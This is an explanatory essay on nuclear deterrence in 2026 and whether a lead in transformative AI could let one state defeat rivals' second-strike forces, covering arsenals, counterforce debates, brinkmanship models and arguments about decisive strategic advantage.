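# Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategic Effects of Transformative AI

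## What is nuclear deterrence, and why does it matter to a contest over AI?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of dissuading another state from attacking, or from taking some other step, by threatening nuclear retaliation. It has shaped relations between the great powers since the 1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for four decades without fighting a full-scale war against each other, and most accounts attribute this in good part to their nuclear arsenals. Deterrence rests on the technical fact that neither side could destroy the other's weapons quickly and completely enough to escape retaliation.

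Advanced AI could change that. Governments and companies are competing to build systems that could do much of the work of scientists, engineers and soldiers, and some of the people involved expect the winner to gain power over everyone else. Whether they are right depends largely on what happens to nuclear weapons.

### First and second strikes

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a state deters a rival by convincing it that its goal is too difficult or too uncertain to pursue, or that the penalty would outweigh the gain. Nuclear weapons deter almost entirely through the threat of a penalty, because a country can't do much to stop a large salvo of incoming missiles but can promise to retaliate.

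A promise to retaliate deters only if the state could still keep it after being attacked. A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens the exchange, and a second strike is the victim's reply. A state has a secure second strike if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two states each have a secure second strike against the other, the result is mutual assured destruction, in which starting a nuclear war would be suicidal for either.

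An attacker can try to avoid retaliation through counterforce, which means hitting the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate at all is called a disarming, or "splendid", first strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) notes that military planners never stopped thinking about such a strike because a successful one could begin and end a great-power war within hours, leaving the loser at the winner's mercy.

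The threat of retaliation deters only some attacks, though. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to justify risking a Russian counterstrike. A nuclear threat is credible when it protects something a state would plausibly take that risk to defend, above all its own territory.

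### Silos, trucks, submarines and bombers

States put nuclear weapons on land-based missiles, submarines and aircraft, which differ in how they could survive an attack and how they could be destroyed.

Some land-based missiles are kept in silos, which are hardened shafts in the ground. Anyone with satellite photographs can find a silo, so these missiles depend on the silo withstanding an attack or on being launched before the attack lands. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter on warhead numbers in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that one attacking missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and so threaten the missiles in as many as ten silos. A government that fears losing its silos this way has a reason to fire early. The policy of firing on evidence of an incoming attack, before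 it lands, is called launch on warning. Russia and the United States have for decades cited this threat to their silos as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert, and between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert today.

Other land-based missiles ride on large trucks, which move between hiding places under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Ballistic missile submarines hide in the ocean, where they can stay submerged for months, and most analysts regard them as the hardest nuclear forces to destroy. Bombers are easy targets on the ground, but their crews can take off on warning and turn back if the warning proves false. A country with land-based missiles, submarines and bombers has a triad, so an attacker must solve several quite different problems at once.

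### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for possible use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. "Deployed" in the table below means on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The other stockpiled warheads are in storage and would need some preparation before use.

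| State | Military stockpile | Of which deployed | Main nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silo and mobile missiles, submarines, bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Silo missiles, submarines, bombers |
| China | 620 | 34 | Silo and mobile missiles, submarines, bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | Submarines, aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | Submarines |
| India | 190 | 12 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines |
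| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly submarines |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles |

These are estimates, and those for Israel and North Korea are especially rough. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reports that the most recent official American count was 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia had approximately 4,600, which is slightly above the SIPRI figure, but differences of that size hardly matter here.

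China's stockpile matters more because it is growing. The Pentagon put it in the low 200s in 2020 and the low 600s in 2024, and expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That projection deserves some caution. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) can match even the current figure to observable forces only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built silos. It also notes that in 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the actual number was far lower. SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 during 2025, whereas reaching 1,000 by 2030 would take roughly 75 to 95 a year. Still, the growth is feasible, because China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads. It would need to produce more to go far beyond that.

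No treaty now limits these arsenals. New START, the last agreement between Washington and Moscow, held each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. (The deployed totals in the table are higher partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons its base held.) The two governments also lost the treaty's exchange of data about their forces. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reported that they pledged a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but agreed on no limits. China's position is that the United States and Russia must cut deeply before it accepts a cap. Its stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one, so it has little motive to change that position, as the Associated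 Press noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

### How four states protect their weapons

The United States relies most on submarines. About 12 of its 14 ballistic missile submarines are available to carry missiles at any time. Together they carry some 970 deployed warheads, well over half of the American strategic total, or about 80 per submarine. Another 400 warheads are on Minuteman III missiles in silos, one per missile, and about 300 more weapons are at bomber bases. The country has no truck-mounted missiles. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that Americans would not have tolerated nuclear weapons being driven around their cities.

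Russia relies more heavily on land-based missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its 324 long-range land-based missiles, some in silos and some on trucks, carry about 892 warheads, compared with about 704 on its submarines. The submarines generally stay close to Russia, where the rest of the navy and the air force can help guard them.

China, by contrast, long kept its warheads in storage, apart from the missiles, and accepted a slow reply in return for tight political control. It still stores nearly all of them, and Kristensen and colleagues think that Xi's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the missile force, makes it unlikely that he would hand warheads to the military in normal times. But China's hardware suggests a move towards a faster response. It now has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, more than either Russia or the United States, and 320 of them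 are new silos. It is unclear how many of the silos hold missiles. The Pentagon reported more than 100, while SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports "hundreds". China's six submarines conduct near-continuous patrols, possibly with live warheads. The Pentagon believes that China is building towards what it calls an early warning counterstrike. Satellites would spot an enemy launch within 90 seconds, a command centre would have the alert within three or four minutes, and ground radars would check it, leaving time to fire before the attack landed.

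Britain has the simplest system. It owns four ballistic missile submarines and keeps at least one on patrol at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard. An attacker that destroyed every other British weapon in port would still face those 40, each several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, so the size of a stockpile is a poor measure by itself. On an ordinary day, the survival of Britain's force depends on nobody finding one submarine.

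### What counts as an AI lead

Writers on this subject use several terms for advanced AI, often loosely. Transformative AI means AI that, however it works, changes economic and military power as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. OpenAI's charter, which Goldstein and Salib quote, defines AGI somewhat differently, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work.

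A decisive strategic advantage is a political and military lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. A country with the world's only superintelligence could still lack this advantage if even one rival could destroy its cities in nuclear retaliation.

As of December 2026, the contest over AI is well under way. The United States and China were still competing over AI chips when they went into the Shenzhen summit, as Kang noted. In July, leading technologists had warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", which would speed up further AI progress. Daryl Kimball quotes this warning in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) and adds that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into their conventional forces and into nuclear command and control. Nuclear command and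 control consists of the sensors, people, procedures and communications a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI's main role there is still in support work, such as maintenance and training simulators, and not in targeting or launch decisions. Secrecy around these systems prevents outsiders from confirming this.

### If the second strike survives, and if it fails

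Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, first concede much to those who expect AI to be militarily decisive. They imagine that one country alone has AGI, and with it better missiles, millions of autonomous drones and cyberattacks on an unmatched scale. That country might well win a conventional war against any opponent, perhaps against all of them together. But a nuclear-armed opponent facing conquest could still destroy it. So if AGI leaves the second strike intact, winning the race to build it would not let a country rule the world.

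The winner of an AI race would still gain a lot. Nuclear powers do not usually threaten nuclear war over distant conflicts, so the side with stronger conventional forces can expect to win them. Goldstein and Salib give the example of an America that has lost the race. It could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could no longer do much about Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, because a threat of nuclear war over those waters would not be believable.

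If AGI does defeat the second strike, the leading country could threaten nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, and might demand tribute or annex territory. Goldstein and Salib do not claim to know whether AGI will have this effect.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, arrive at the same two possibilities from present-day politics. The American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to make either government do what it wants, largely because both have nuclear weapons. An AI lead would widen such gaps, but on this reasoning nuclear weapons would still limit what the leading country could make its rivals do. The reasoning draws on the Cold War thesis of the nuclear revolution, which holds that secure second strikes make relative military power much less important. Winter-Levy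 and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably hold, though they allow that a sudden jump in AI capabilities could threaten it in ways nobody can yet predict.

The second half of the argument is weaker than the first. A state that has lost its deterrent is exposed, but others may still be unable to govern it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention the Taliban, who outlasted a vastly stronger United States over two decades. The comparison is limited because the United States never threatened Afghanistan with annihilation, and a government facing that threat with no way to retaliate might concede a great deal without being occupied. At most, the argument supports the claim that removing a state's deterrent may bring control over it.

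The answer could also differ by rival. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and no operational missile submarines, while Russia has nearly 1,800 deployed warheads spread across silos, trucks, submarines and bomber bases. An AI lead large enough to disarm North Korea might be useless against Russia, and a decisive strategic advantage requires success against every nuclear power.

For retaliation to happen, some weapons must survive the attack, the order to use them must reach their crews, and enough missiles must get through to their targets. An attacker can try to prevent retaliation at any of these points, as Lalwani explained for 80,000 Hours. It could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a disarming first strike, which would require locating every submarine and mobile launcher. It could disable nuclear command and control, so that surviving crews never receive an order. Or it could build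 missile defences strong enough to intercept what the rival launches.

An attacker can also combine these methods. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* observes that a defence against retaliatory missiles would let a state tolerate an imperfect first strike. As a hypothetical example, if an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads and then shot down half of the remainder, about 90 warheads would still arrive.

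## Do nuclear weapons really cancel advantages in wealth and arms?

In Pimpale's hypothetical attack on Russia, about 90 warheads would still reach the attacker. Whether 90, 9 or even one would be enough to stop a government from attacking depends on why nuclear weapons deter, which strategists have argued about since the 1940s. The usual view is that a nuclear-armed state can be smaller, poorer and worse armed than its rival and still be safe.

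### Hurting an enemy without beating its army

Before nuclear weapons, a country that wanted to devastate its enemy's population usually had to defeat the enemy's armed forces first. An army therefore protected the people behind it, and its chances of holding out depended on how many soldiers, tanks and aircraft it had compared with the other side. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nuclear weapons remove this step, so a state that is losing a war on every front can still destroy its enemy's cities.

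The political scientist James Fearon applies Schelling's point to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks people often misunderstand why the bomb was revolutionary because they look only at the size of the explosion. Many earlier wars ruined the loser, but when both sides have nuclear weapons, the winner can expect ruin too. By 1946, Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, had concluded that armed forces, which had existed to win wars, now had to avert them, in a passage that the Modern War Institute quotes.

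Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and other political scientists built these ideas into the thesis of the nuclear revolution. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review essay on the thesis and its recent critics, says its core claim is that military victory is impossible once both sides have a secure second strike. Past a certain level of destruction, neither side can come out of a war appreciably better off than the other, so extra warheads or tanks don't help. The thesis also holds that this stalemate will last.

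States with secure arsenals were also supposed to have little reason to race for more weapons, collect allies or fight over strategic territory, since none of this could change who would win. They would not need to worry if a rival grew richer. Crises would become rare, because once victory is out of reach, the main advantage left is caring more about the outcome, and the state defending the status quo usually cares more than the state trying to change it. There is some evidence for this last idea in research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, which *Just Like Yesterday?* cites. They found that both nuclear weapons and nuclear superiority help states to deter others but not to compel them.

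In practice, it is often unclear who is defending what. A single crisis can involve several issues, and each government may believe that it is the one being challenged and that the other will back down first.

The core of the thesis could be true even if most of these further predictions were false. Nuclear powers might keep competing for arms, allies and territory even though none of them could conquer another. The critics mostly attack the predictions, and they concede that major war between nuclear powers has become less likely. The core matters more than the predictions to a state worried about a rival's AI.

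Some governments have acted as if nuclear weapons do cancel advantages in wealth and arms. Britain and France never tried to match Russia's arsenal. According to *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), they sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences, a requirement that stays the same however many warheads Russia builds.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon compares a great-power war in the pre-nuclear world to a wrestling match. The bigger, stronger and more skilful side can throw the other even if it cares less about the result. An intense conflict between states with secure second strikes is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even some limited nuclear damage. A side that is losing on the battlefield still has its missiles, so it can keep bidding. The outcome then depends at least as much on how badly each side wants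 what is in dispute as on its military strength. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the balance of nerves matters more than the balance of power.

North Korea is Fearon's main example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but still can't safely invade it. Fearon argues this is because Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

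Nuclear weapons have probably made North Korea safer, but we can't tell from this case by how much. Fearon acknowledges that the country could do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles, and nobody invaded it in the five decades between the Korean War armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006.

It is also unclear whether North Korea has a secure second strike. If its 60 or so warheads deter the United States even without one, it is because no American president could be sure of destroying them all. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* places this idea at the optimistic end of expert opinion, which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small probability of retaliation is enough.

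Fearon doesn't think the auction is safe. Conquest becomes very unlikely, but the risk of nuclear war remains, and it grows the more strongly both sides feel. He gives Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as examples.

### How much risk will a state accept?

A threat of nuclear war against a state that can retaliate is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), Daniel Ellsberg described this problem as a game in which the victim of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish the victim. To make punishment seem plausible, the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something that it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Schelling added that a state doesn't have to threaten a deliberate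 nuclear war. It can instead do something that might start one by accident, such as fighting a limited war, and leave the other side to decide whether the dispute is worth that risk.

A simple calculation shows how a government might decide. Suppose a state can either concede or stand firm. If it stands firm, there is a probability r that the dispute ends in nuclear war, and otherwise the other side gives way. Let W be the value of prevailing and C the cost of nuclear war, both measured relative to conceding, so that conceding is worth zero. The expected value of standing firm is

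(1 − r) × W − r × C

and standing firm is at least as good as conceding when this is zero or more. Rearranging gives

r ≤ W / (W + C)

The right-hand side is the state's critical risk, meaning the highest chance of nuclear war that it will accept before it gives way.

Suppose a defender values prevailing at 50 and nuclear war at −100. Its critical risk is 50/150, or one in three. The challenger also values nuclear war at −100 but values prevailing at only 10, so its critical risk is 10/110, or one in eleven. If the danger rises gradually, the challenger should back down first, when the chance of war passes about 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real governments can only guess at each other's, but the example shows why wealth might not help. Tripling the challenger's economy wouldn't make the prize more valuable to it or nuclear war less terrible, so its critical risk would still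 be one in eleven.

Now suppose the challenger finds a way to limit the damage it would suffer, and C falls from 100 to 20. Its critical risk rises to 10/30, or one in three, which is the same as the defender's. The challenger doesn't want the prize any more than before, but the defender can no longer count on outlasting it. Only the ratio of C to W matters in the formula, so cutting the damage from nuclear war to a fifth has the same effect on a state's willingness to run risks as wanting the prize five times as much.

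Wealth and technology could become important again if a rich state turned its money into weapons that destroy enemy missiles before launch, or into defences that stop them afterwards. But modest progress wouldn't change much, as the table shows for a challenger whose W is 10.

| Challenger's cost of nuclear war (C) | Highest chance of war it will accept |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9% |
| 80 | 11% |
| 50 | 17% |
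| 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 50% |

Even halving the damage leaves the challenger far short of the defender's 33 per cent.

### Where conventional forces still count

The formula treats the chance of nuclear war as fixed, but armies can affect it. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, observes that the military balance plays almost no role in the standard models, largely because the modellers assumed it away. In some real crises, leaders have faced a trade-off between power and risk, because using more force puts more pressure on the opponent but also makes escalation more likely. When Powell adds this trade-off, he finds that a challenger uses less force the more likely the defender is to have greater resolve.

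*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) presents a later model with a less reassuring result. In this model, a conventional war can turn nuclear at any moment through an accident or a misjudgement, so longer wars are more dangerous, and evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer. The war turns nuclear at a constant rate n and ends conventionally at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning and α sets how quickly wars end in general. If n and α are set equal for illustration, an even fight has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, compared with about 8 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A state with overwhelming conventional forces might therefore act quickly and decisively because it fears nuclear war. Schram thinks this helps to explain how the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution in 1956.

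*Threading the Needle* (2025) likewise argues that a conventional threat can coerce a nuclear-armed state. One condition is that the challenger's operation could succeed without escalating to a level the challenger wants to avoid.

Schram's model, though, explicitly covers only disputes that neither side considers worth a deliberate nuclear strike. A government facing conquest would have good reason to order one, and winning quickly would then not protect the invader.

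### Why the Cold War rivals kept competing

The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing over nuclear weapons after each could destroy the other, although the broad version of the thesis implies that they should have lost interest. During the 1970s, the United States worked on missiles accurate enough to destroy silos, ways to hunt Soviet submarines, and the intelligence needed for both. Believers in the thesis generally blamed the continued competition on military organisations and the arms industry.

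Brendan Rittenhouse Green's book *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) offers a different explanation, which Green and four other scholars debate in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021). Green concludes from some 20,000 pages of archival documents that civilian leaders chose to compete because they didn't trust the stalemate to last, since a force that was safe might become vulnerable within ten years. They also thought that making the Soviet Union doubt its own deterrent could discourage it from starting crises, reassure American allies and force it to spend money on protecting its weapons. Green's account also makes sense of American arms control policy, because the treaties capped the number of weapons, where the Soviet Union had an advantage, and left the United States free to compete on technology.

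American officials also worried about their own weapons. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes a fear that Soviet missiles would be able to destroy American silos from the early 1980s. Those silos held the only American weapons that could attack Soviet silos. The argument was that a president who had lost them could retaliate only against cities, and wouldn't dare, because the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return. This fear significantly influenced the decision to seek land-based missiles that could survive an attack and then hit Soviet silos. The worry makes little sense under the nuclear revolution thesis, since the president could still have destroyed the Soviet Union.

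Charles Glaser, who helped develop the thesis, replies in the roundtable that its supporters never thought a state could ignore its rival's weapons. They wanted the United States to keep several kinds of nuclear force so that it would have time to respond if one became vulnerable. George Perkovich goes further in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack* (Perkovich, 2021) and accuses Green of attacking a straw man.

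Glaser's stronger objection is that the documents show civilian leaders repeatedly asking for better counterforce weapons, but rarely show anyone working out how many Soviet weapons would survive an attack or how much damage those could do. One partial exception is a 1972 analysis for the National Security Council, which found that improved American missiles could leave only 35 Soviet intercontinental missiles intact. Glaser notes that Green doesn't say whether the analysis counted the warheads on Soviet submarines. Fiona Cunningham, another participant, couldn't find any serious account of how leaders expected to get their way in a crisis while the Soviet Union could still destroy a handful of American cities. Green therefore has good evidence that American leaders wanted a nuclear advantage, but much weaker evidence that they knew what they would do with it.

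For decades China kept a small arsenal intended only for retaliation, and in 2021 Cunningham joked that a book about China would probably be called *The Revolution that Succeeded*. But China's stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020, which looks more like what Green would expect from a government that fears for its deterrent.

### Could the United States have disarmed the Soviet Union?

Green's argument is stronger if the stalemate was fragile, and the most striking evidence that it was concerns missile submarines. For most of the Cold War, outside experts assumed that these submarines were practically invulnerable. Austin Long and Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the experts were wrong about the Soviet ones.

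The United States had a network of listening devices called the Sound Surveillance System, ships that towed long arrays of underwater microphones, and programmes for intercepting Soviet signals. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of water, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. American submarines could sail straight into the open ocean from either coast. A former senior intelligence official told Green and Long that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every deployed Soviet missile submarine "on a signal".

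That is one anonymous recollection of something the United States never tried to do. In *Article Review 41* (Ross, 2015), which is otherwise admiring, Andrew Ross expects sceptics to object to how often Long and Green use words like "likely" and "could have". But Glaser accepts that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than the public literature had suggested, and admits with some reluctance that this is a problem for a theory he helped build.

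Even so, the Soviet Union seems to have kept its ability to retaliate throughout. Its submarines were most exposed when its silos were still very hard to destroy. American missiles later became accurate enough to threaten the silos, but by then the Soviet navy had better submarines and used them more carefully, and the first truck-mounted missiles were entering service. Green agrees that the stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War. But it may have been closer to breaking down than anyone outside government realised, and Glaser doubts that the Soviet Union had enough mobile missiles to stay secure if the competition had continued.

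Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology has since helped attackers by making it harder for states to hide and protect their weapons. A short version for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017 better guidance had raised this to about 90 per cent.

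Suppose an enemy has 200 silos and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. One warhead per silo would have left about 182 silos intact in 1985, and would leave about 20 at the 2017 figure. With two warheads per silo, about 166 would have survived in 1985, and about 2 would survive at the 2017 figure. The calculation assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive, but a government that launches on warning would try to fire them before then.

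Lieber and Press argue that hiding has become harder too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled badly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. It is harder to say whether these improvements are enough to find submarines and missile trucks reliably.

They don't conclude that nuclear weapons have stopped working. They think the most powerful countries can still keep their arsenals safe, but weaker countries with small arsenals will struggle to do so. *Just Like Yesterday?* explains that they also think a vulnerable arsenal can endanger its owner. The small Soviet force of the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime, but if war had broken out anyway, the United States would have had a strong motive and a good opportunity to destroy that force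 with nuclear weapons.

*The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021), a review of Lieber and Press's book of the same name, objects that nuclear weapons do change war, because they can end civilisation and both sides share the risk. This is true, but it doesn't answer the argument about weaker states, because the two sides no longer share the risk equally if one can remove most of the risk to itself.

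Wealth matters more on this account than Fearon's discussion of North Korea implies. As the historian Marc Trachtenberg points out in the roundtable, if effort can shift the nuclear balance in politically meaningful ways, the political contest becomes partly an economic one. A poor state can ignore its rival's wealth only while it can afford to keep its second strike secure, and the cost of doing so will depend on what the rival can build.

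### Two cities or twenty?

No president tried to use whatever capability the United States had against Soviet submarines in the 1970s, and no other leader has trusted a counterforce advantage enough to launch a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. Trachtenberg finds Green's book convincing, but he points out that if the prospect of only a handful of surviving weapons is enough to prevent a first strike, it is hard to see what political use a counterforce capability could have.

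Green replies to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who wrote in 1959 that a retaliatory force had to clear six separate hurdles, such as surviving a surprise attack and penetrating the enemy's defences, and that clearing only one was of no use. Green thinks partial success does matter, because with so much at stake, even partial progress towards a disarming first strike will worry the other side and affect how it behaves.

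The absence of any attack doesn't refute this. It is good evidence that leaders have found the remaining danger too great, at least in peacetime. But a state might get its way in a crisis thanks to a capability it would never choose to use, because its rival feared suffering more in a war.

Matthew Kroenig developed the best-known version of this idea, in which the state with the superior arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and so is willing to run greater risks. The historical record doesn't fit it neatly. Reviewers of his book in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 10-25* point to India, which showed restraint against Pakistan in the 1999 Kargil crisis despite its nuclear superiority, and to China, which initially accepted serious risks in its 1969 border conflict with a far better-armed Soviet Union. These two cases can't settle the matter, since the weaker side may have cared more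 in both, but they do suggest that superiority is easily outweighed.

Supporters and opponents of damage limitation fundamentally disagree about how C falls as the number of surviving weapons falls. In the silo example, firing two warheads at each silo instead of one reduced the number of surviving missiles from 20 to 2. If each surviving missile destroyed one city, the attacker would lose two cities instead of twenty. Supporters see an enormous difference between these outcomes and think a president would too. Opponents think losing even two cities would be so catastrophic that no ordinary dispute could justify the risk.

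The formula shows that the challenger's critical risk depends heavily on how harm rises with the number of cities lost. If the challenger again has a W of 10, and losing twenty cities does 100 units of harm, its critical risk is one in eleven. If harm is proportional to the number of cities, losing only two does 10 units of harm, and the critical risk rises to one in two, so the challenger would be willing to run a greater risk than the defender. But if losing the first two cities does most of the harm, say 80 units, the critical risk is only one in nine. In that case, destroying 99 per cent of the enemy's silos gives the challenger almost no extra leverage.

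Glaser is in the second camp. He describes a spectrum from a small chance of someday acquiring a modest damage-limiting capability to the ability to prevent retaliation completely. He thinks only a small part of that spectrum would bring significant benefits. Even a state that was certain it had a modest capability would gain little, because the damage it could still suffer would far outweigh anything in dispute.

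American leaders' statements about terrorism suggest that the prospect of losing one or two cities would probably deter a president in a dispute of secondary importance. Boyd points out that these leaders treat a single terrorist nuclear bomb as intolerable, yet maintain forces configured for first strikes that could bring retaliation many times worse. They can't fully mean both, and it seems more likely that they mean what they say about the terrorist bomb.

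There is still a case for damage limitation apart from bargaining. If a nuclear war started by accident, or because the other side attacked, losing two cities would be far better than losing twenty. But weapons bought for this purpose look to a rival like preparations for a disarming first strike. Ross warns that they could set off an arms race and tempt governments to strike early in a crisis. A programme that reduced the damage from nuclear war by a fifth but doubled the chance of one would raise the expected damage by 60 per cent.

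Glaser's position also depends on how much is at stake. His claim that the damage would dwarf the stakes fits most past disputes between nuclear powers, which were over things worth much less to the challenger than its own cities. A government that believed it was competing for permanent dominance might think differently. If it valued victory at 100 and expected a nuclear war to cost it 80, its critical risk would be above one in two. Its rival, facing permanent subordination, would have just as much reason to accept more risk.

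## Why do some expect an AI lead to bring decisive advantage?

The fear that losing an AI race would mean permanent subordination comes from an argument with four steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, which speeds up progress. Whichever project is slightly ahead when this happens then pulls much further ahead. Next, its AI does the work of weapons scientists, engineers and factory workers. Finally, the leading state fields weapons that its rivals can't counter, even with nuclear retaliation. Writers who share the conclusion rely on different steps, and some steps have much better support than others.

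### How a small lead could grow

The statistician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism in 1965, as Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. A machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could do the same again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built on this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises and discusses the relevant chapter.

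Bostrom's argument relies mainly on the first two steps. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, the first project to start would probably finish before the second had begun. If the change took decades, many projects would go through it together and none would get far ahead. Suppose instead that the change takes a year, with people doing most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months and the AI doing most of it for the last three. A project that starts six months ahead of its nearest rival will reach superintelligence three months before the rival's AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself.

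A simpler calculation shows a similar effect. Suppose the AI capability of two countries doubles at the same steady rate, with one country seven months behind the other.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage from a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times |
| 3 months | 5 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

The lead in time is the same in every row. This is why the speed of AI progress matters as much as who is ahead, and why reaching superintelligence a week early wouldn't be worth much by itself. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the gap in capabilities is what counts, and that China is unlikely to lose its standing if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's.

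The calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, ideas leak, people change jobs and spies steal secrets. Bostrom accepted this, but thought that a follower that fell far enough behind might be unable to use what it learned.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, thinks technology usually spreads before a small group can exploit it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a good objection to one company taking over, but a much weaker one to a large state doing so. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so a threefold increase that nobody else shared would match everyone else combined.

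The likelihood of a decisive lead also depends on the type of AI. Pimpale points out that when Bostrom was writing, many people in the field expected hand-programmed systems that could rewrite themselves in hours. Today's large language models need long and expensive training, so Pimpale expects the progression from human level to superintelligence to take months or years. Several projects could then be going through it at the same time, which makes a decisive lead less likely.

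### From faster research to better weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest account of the later steps in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's army was the world's fourth-largest and had plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

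These figures are roughly consistent. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a two-year lead would be worth about 20 years of ordinary progress. But a seven-month lead would be worth only about six years. To turn seven months into 25 years, research would have to run at more than 40 times its normal pace. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI improves quickly enough, and this calculation gives some idea of the speed required.

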